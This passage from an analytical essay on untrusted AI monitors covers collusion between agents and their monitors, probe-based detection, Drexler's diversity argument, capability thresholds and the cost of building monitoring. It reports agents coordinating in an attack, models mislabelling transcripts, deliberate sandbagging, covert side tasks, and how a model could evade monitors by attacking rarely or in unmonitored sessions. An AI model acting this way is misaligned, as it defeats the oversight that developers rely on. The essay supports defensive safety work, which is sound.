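Extra copies of the monitor add almost no protection unless the model colludes inconsistently. A developer can get some idea of how consistent the model is by running the monitor repeatedly on the same transcript. If nine copies return a score of 8 and one returns 90 with a specific explanation, a person should read the session. Flagging such outliers raises the number of false alarms, and the benefit will shrink if newer models behave more consistently.

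### Reading collusion from activations

Colluding models that write nothing suspicious may still differ internally from honest ones. Rose, Cullen and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) using linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's activations. They trained the probes on committees of four agents that discussed a question and then voted. In half the runs, some agents had secretly agreed to push the worse option.

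The probe gives each agent a score, and the researchers tried several ways of combining the scores. One subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1 give 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, which suggests that two agents stand apart from the rest. If all four scored about 0.2, the result would be close to zero.

Rose and colleagues then applied the probes to a card game in which one agent secretly passed information to a partner through ordinary conversation. They used models from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, although none of the probes had been trained on the game. Reading the conversation to detect collusion worked badly. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion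 when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

The method would probably perform worse in practice than its scores here. The card game had only 40 runs, too few to measure the very low false-alarm rates a company needs. No single way of combining scores was best across all the tasks, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The probes also transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. A working probe would be most valuable for this kind of collusion, because in one such setting the agents mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 cases.

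Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suggest that probes may have scored highly just by detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluder in the Oxford training data had received and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the instruction and refused. The Oxford type of probe could not distinguish these agents from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

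The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace of its own. Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents a free choice under identical instructions and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction. It caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is four times what the company in the earlier examples could handle.

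In the test most relevant to untrusted monitoring, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the models' weights instead of giving it as an instruction. Their probes separated these models from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that learned in training to protect its copies would resemble these models more than it would resemble an agent following a secret order. But the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other effect of the training. They also had honest versions for comparison. If a developer's model has acquired such a disposition, every copy has it, so a method that looks for outliers among copies may find nothing unusual.

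The Oxford definition of collusion has another gap because it requires the members of a group to communicate, if only by observing each other's actions. A monitor observes the agent, but the agent may never see anything the monitor does. The definition arguably excludes two copies that separately reach the same unstated decision, and the card game doesn't test for this case.

### Drexler's argument from diversity

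Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people needn't expect advanced AI systems to collude against them. He was thinking mainly of systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks. Developers decide how many such systems to use, how to train them, what each one knows and whom it can contact. They can ask one system for a plan and several others to find flaws in it.

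When several systems could expose a deceptive plan, it survives only if all of them stay silent, each without knowing what the others will do. If five independent critics each had a 60% chance of staying silent, there would be only about an 8% chance that all five did. Drexler thinks collusion is even more fragile when the systems have different aims and abilities, can't communicate freely, have no continuing relationship and gain by exposing one another.

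Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, had rejected this kind of scheme earlier the same year in *AGI Ruin*. He expects sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so supposed rivals would behave like a single agent. Today's models show little sign of that ability, but his objection implies that Drexler's safeguards would weaken as models improve, which is when developers would most want to rely on them.

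A more immediate objection is that real systems are less diverse than the argument requires. A few companies build the most capable models using similar methods, and models from different companies already share many of their mistakes. Models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that five critics are independent of one another.

The Hugging Face incident also counts against some of Drexler's assumptions. OpenAI had intended to prevent the agents from communicating, but they found a way to do it. They gave up some of their own chances in order to help one another, rather than exposing one another for advantage. Drexler's supporters can fairly reply that these were mostly copies of one model with a common goal, which is close to the opposite of what he recommends. The DeepMind result fits his view better, since competition seems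 to have encouraged some agents to report even though they were identical.

When the monitor is a copy of the agent, most of his conditions fail.

| What makes collusion fragile | When the monitor is a copy of the agent |
|---|---|
| Different aims | Fails if the aim comes from training, because both had the same training |
| Different knowledge and abilities | Fails, except for what each has read in its own session |
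| Many independent decisions | Holds only to the extent that copies vary from run to run |
| Restricted communication | Can hold, but achieves less because copies can predict one another |
| No continuing relationship | Can hold if neither keeps memories, though every new copy brings the same dispositions |
| A gain from exposing others | Fails if the copies don't have separate interests |

Monitoring an agent with an earlier model from the same company, as Anthropic does, restores some of the differences between monitor and agent. The monitor was trained differently and may not share an aim that the newer agent acquired later, but both could still have any disposition that came from training methods or data they share.

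## At which capability levels it is still worth building

A developer deciding whether to build an untrusted monitor learns little from a model's name or release date. For example, according to thezvi, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Neither score measures how well Model 2 could hide something from a monitor or how honestly it would report on another model, so the developer has to measure both directly.

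### Four levels

Four measurements matter most. The developer compares how much of the same planted sabotage a trusted monitor and a strong monitor each catch, at a false-alarm rate its reviewers can handle. It estimates how many real cases the strong monitor would mistake for tests. It checks whether model instances can carry out a shared plan that an honest monitor would miss. Finally, it gives its reviewers some flagged cases whose correct answers it already knows and counts how many they judge correctly.

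| Level | What the measurements show | What to do with the untrusted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The trusted monitor catches nearly as much as the strong one | Drop it |
| Wide gap | The strong monitor catches far more, and models can neither separate tests from real cases nor coordinate unseen | Add it, or replace the trusted monitor if review time is very short |
| Unproven honesty | Models can separate tests from real cases, coordinate unseen, or both | Add it, but don't let it replace another check |
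| Uncheckable flags | Reviewers can't tell correct flags from wrong ones | Drop it, except where a program can confirm its flags |

A company can be at several levels at once. A small model may be good enough to spot a leaked password but useless for judging whether an agent ran a safety experiment properly.

### When the gap is small

Suppose a trusted monitor catches 80% of planted acts and a strong monitor catches 85% if it is honest. Replacing the trusted monitor with the strong one raises the expected catch rate only if the chance of collusion is below about 6%. At a 5% chance, the gain is less than one percentage point. No developer can estimate the chance of collusion precisely enough to justify the change.

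Running both monitors could help more. If both are honest and their misses are independent, the pair would catch 97%. But a second trusted model with different training could provide much of the same benefit, and the developer would not have to worry about its honesty.

If the gap soon widens, as supporters of capable monitors would argue, the company will need a strong monitor with a long record. That is a good reason to run one on a sample of old transcripts and keep the scores, but it doesn't justify building a full system yet.

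### When the gap is wide

Once agents can do things that a trusted monitor can't follow, a strong monitor is worth building even if its developer has serious doubts about it. In the earlier example with catch rates of 30% and 85%, the strong monitor would be expected to catch more than the trusted one until the chance of collusion reaches 65%. Planted tests are still informative at this capability level, so the developer can also use them to investigate its doubts.

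Anthropic adds that agents that very rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents if their failures are independent. If an agent and its monitor each fail independently in one session in 100, both fail in only one session in 10,000. But if the same trigger affects both, they could fail together in one session in 100, and the monitor would add no protection against that trigger.

Incomplete coverage is also less harmful at this level. In April, Anthropic's monitoring missed some agent work, and a sufficiently aware model could in principle have predicted where. But when the company asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these gaps. Anthropic therefore treats the missing coverage as a fixed reduction in the catch rate. For example, a monitor that catches 85% of bad acts and covers 80% of sessions would catch 68% overall.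 An agent that knew which sessions were unmonitored could act badly only in those, reducing the catch rate to zero, so a developer should ask every new model to guess the monitoring system's weaknesses.

Replacing the trusted monitor would be a mistake in most cases, because it costs little to run and can give early warning of collusion. If the two monitors' misses are independent, an honest strong monitor should miss 15% of what the trusted monitor catches, so the trusted monitor would be the only one to catch 4.5% of bad acts. If the strong monitor colluded on everything, that share would rise to 30%. With two bad acts a week, the company would then find such a case about every 12 days instead of every 11 weeks.

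A company with very few reviewers might still choose to replace the trusted monitor. It could keep the trusted monitor's scores and have people review only the sessions where the two monitors disagree most.

### When nobody can certify the monitor's honesty

Of the abilities that define this level, coordination is easier to manage than test recognition, as long as the tests still work. If models coordinate but can't recognise tests, planted cases still expose a colluding monitor, so the developer can estimate the chance of collusion and drop the monitor if it is too high. If models recognise tests but show no sign of coordinating, the strong monitor may go on working well, but its clean test results are no longer good evidence of that.

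Using models as judges already raises some concern. Anthropic and outside researchers ran high-stakes simulations in which leading models sometimes mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

An untrusted monitor can still be useful here because a person can check a flag even if its source is unreliable, but checking a low score means reading the session. The developer should therefore act on the monitor's flags but not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a session is safe. When deciding what an agent may do, the developer should rely only on the trusted monitor, the access limits and the other checks that would still work if the untrusted monitor gave false scores.

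A colluding monitor could also raise so many false alarms that reviewers miss the sessions that matter. The company can limit this by giving the untrusted monitor a fixed share of the review queue, perhaps 20 of the company's 50 weekly reviews.

Supporters of capable monitors would consider this rule wasteful. Most sessions are harmless and get low scores, so the company would be ignoring nearly all of the monitor's output. Supporters could make a better case for trusting low scores with evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor's cooperation, such as results from the test described earlier, in which a developer suppresses the monitor's awareness of being tested.

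People who expect all monitoring to stop paying off eventually object on more practical grounds, doubting that a busy company would keep ignoring thousands of reassuring scores, especially when wider permissions would save its engineers time. If a company can't ignore those scores, it may be safer without the monitor.

### When people can't judge the flags

A correct flag is of little use if the reviewer can't tell that it's correct. Suppose a monitor flags 50 sessions for review, and ten of those sessions contain sabotage.

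| Reviewers' accuracy | Real cases confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Share of confirmed cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 60% | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 20% |

At 60% accuracy, the reviewers dismiss four real cases and wrongly confirm 16 others. Acting on every flag without review would be right 20% of the time, so the review adds very little, and an honest monitor can't fix this by catching more real cases.

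However, confirming a problem is often much easier than finding it. An engineer who couldn't have found the disabled access check in the invented coding session can still trigger the rare error and see whether the program lets an unauthorised user in. A script could run the same test. Flags that can be checked this way should remain useful long after people have lost the ability to review the code themselves.

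Research judgements are harder to confirm. Anthropic expects its monitors to catch most kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, except strategic sandbagging. It also says its investigations of suspicious behaviour may not reliably catch subtle misalignment when the evidence is ambiguous. Some reviewers of research work may already be unable to judge the flags they receive.

Supporters of Scientist AI would object to dropping every strong monitor at this level, but the advice wouldn't apply if researchers can establish that such a system is honest, because it would no longer be an untrusted monitor. Other supporters of strong monitors might rely on the monitor to explain its flags in simpler steps. That could help, but a reviewer who depends on the explanation may just be agreeing with whichever model's argument is more persuasive.

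### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Based on the published evidence, the strongest models are at the wide-gap level for most coding work and show some signs of the next level. Small monitors did clearly worse than large ones on METR's transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 still made many mistakes when distinguishing tests from real sessions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated openly enough for an honest monitor to notice.

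Anthropic also measures how well its models carry out a secret side task without detection. In February, it reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts while a monitor read its reasoning. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview scored about 3.8% on transcripts with long reasoning, where earlier models had scored about zero.

The two percentages come from different selections of transcripts, so they don't show a decline. But these abilities don't rise steadily with general capability. On a second test of secret tasks, Mythos Preview was slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. Opus 4.6 was the best at keeping a password secret over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview did about as poorly as the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was also worse than both Opus models at taking an action at a specified low rate.

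A model might fail these tests on purpose, which makes low scores less reassuring. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because a model would have to plan carefully to produce such plausible results without leaving signs in its reasoning. But in a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview once deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. The tests might also underestimate the models because they put the secret in the model's instructions, and such a secret may be harder to keep than a goal the model never has to spell out.

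In April, Anthropic supported its argument that a misaligned model would give the monitors several chances with some arithmetic. If a model has n good opportunities and attacks each with probability 1/n, the chance of exactly one attack is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

For large n, the model has about a 37% chance of attacking exactly once, a 37% chance of never attacking, and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice. Only models that attack need catching, and 58% of those attack just once. At half that attack rate, 77% do.

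Anthropic's better argument is that Mythos Preview did poorly at taking actions at low rates, which suggests it couldn't control its attack rate so precisely. A model that attacks much more often than 1/n will usually give the monitors several chances to catch it. But even a model without precise control might attack only once, because it meets very few situations that trigger the behaviour.

The April results also suggest that a monitor's catch rate could fall suddenly. When a METR staff member tested the system, the monitor detected the model-written attacks in 14 of 15 groups, but almost none of the attacks using the best human-devised strategy. If a future model finds an equally good strategy, even an honest monitor will miss most of its attacks. The developer might see excellent results until shortly before that happens.

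There is less evidence about the newest models. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in an assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept its rating of alignment risk at "low" and again cited uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. That rating combines too many considerations to place the model at one of the four levels.

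Some fairly basic measurements are missing. Published catch rates usually cover a company's strong monitor but not a trusted monitor reading the same sessions, so outsiders can't calculate the gap between the two. There is little evidence on how well a model recognises tests while working as a monitor, or how accurately reviewers judge difficult flags. Outsiders also lack stealth scores for Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's agents that they could fairly compare with Anthropic's.

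Until developers publish more, it seems sensible to treat routine coding as wide-gap work, and to treat the most sensitive work, such as safety research and changes to the monitoring system, as if the monitor's honesty were unproven. In both cases, the company would add a strong monitor and keep the trusted one.

### What developers have written down

A developer could decide in advance which abilities would make its monitoring inadequate. Google DeepMind came close to doing this in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines two levels of instrumental reasoning, both concerning a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to act stealthily.

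At the lower level, these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The framework proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a safeguard. At the higher level, the company can't rule out the same danger even when it monitors the model's outputs and reasoning. The 2025 framework leaves the safeguards for that level to further research.

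Anthropic's rules have changed more than once this year. On 10 February, Anthropic described a rule for models that could automate enough AI research to cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. It required the company to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. The threshold was hard to apply to Opus 4.6. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but Anthropic called the case a grey zone because most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence.

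Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that when a model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, the company commits to describing the model's capabilities and its own monitoring practices, whatever its competitors do. Outsiders can examine these disclosures, but the commitment doesn't set a point at which monitoring is no longer enough. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has sections on risk reports and external review.

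The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was less specific. It listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research areas but set no capability threshold for either.

thezvi takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed the line. He would still prefer them to keep to their thresholds, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception.

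These rules cover the model being monitored, but a developer that relies on an untrusted monitor also needs a rule for the monitor itself. For example, it could stop treating the monitor's low suspicion scores as evidence of safety once the monitor can pass 99% of planted tests while mistaking fewer than half of real cases for tests. The numbers are debatable, but the developer would have chosen them before it had a product waiting for release.

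### Three months to build, and then what?

The time it takes to build a monitoring system can matter as much as its catch rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends three months and 300 units building one, and that each month of use is then worth 100 units after running costs. The company recovers the building cost only if it can keep benefiting from the monitor until at least six months after the work begins.

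| Useful period | Months in use | Value minus building cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | +600 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 |
| 4 months | 1 | −200 |

If the period is either twelve months or four, the company should build the system as long as it thinks the longer period has more than a 25% chance. Building faster helps most when the period is short. Cutting the work to two months raises the time in use from nine months to ten if the period is twelve months, but doubles it from one month to two if the period is four.

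Building is also easier to justify if some of the work remains useful afterwards. If half the building cost goes to things the company would need anyway, the loss in the four-month case is only 50 units, and the longer period needs only about a 6% chance for building to break even.

Logs probably keep their value longest. A company can give old transcripts to a better monitor years later, or search them after an incident elsewhere reveals what to look for. Anthropic found its models' break-ins this way. According to thezvi, the review turned up 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet. The company needed the saved transcripts to find them, though noticing at the time would have been better.

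A review queue also remains useful after its monitor is replaced. The software for summarising sessions, the rules for escalating cases and the reviewers' experience are all useful with a trusted monitor or one from another company. Anthropic changed the model behind its monitor several times in about a year, and updated its analysis tools to handle the growing number of flags. The queue loses most of its value only when people can't judge the cases in it.

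Test sets let a company compare a new monitor with the old one on the same material. Anthropic did this after it began letting a monitor reason in writing before giving its verdict. The new version caught 100% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour, up from 92%, but five of the seven real transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk, down from six. It also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%. Without the old tests, the company would have had trouble judging whether the change was worth the extra flags.

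The company has to add new sabotage to these sets as agents improve, but it can reuse the original sessions, which is cheaper than starting again. A set becomes much less useful if its transcripts end up in a model's training data.

Other parts are closely tied to one model. Alarm thresholds, instructions tuned to a particular monitor and probes trained on its activations may need replacing when the monitor changes. Much of the evidence that the monitor is honest will also need replacing.

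A company that doesn't know how long a strong monitor will stay useful can therefore start with the logs, then build the queue and test sets around a trusted monitor, and leave the strong monitor until last. By then it will have two months of new evidence about its models. If the models have reached a level where the strong monitor isn't worth having, the company can skip it and still use most of what it has built.
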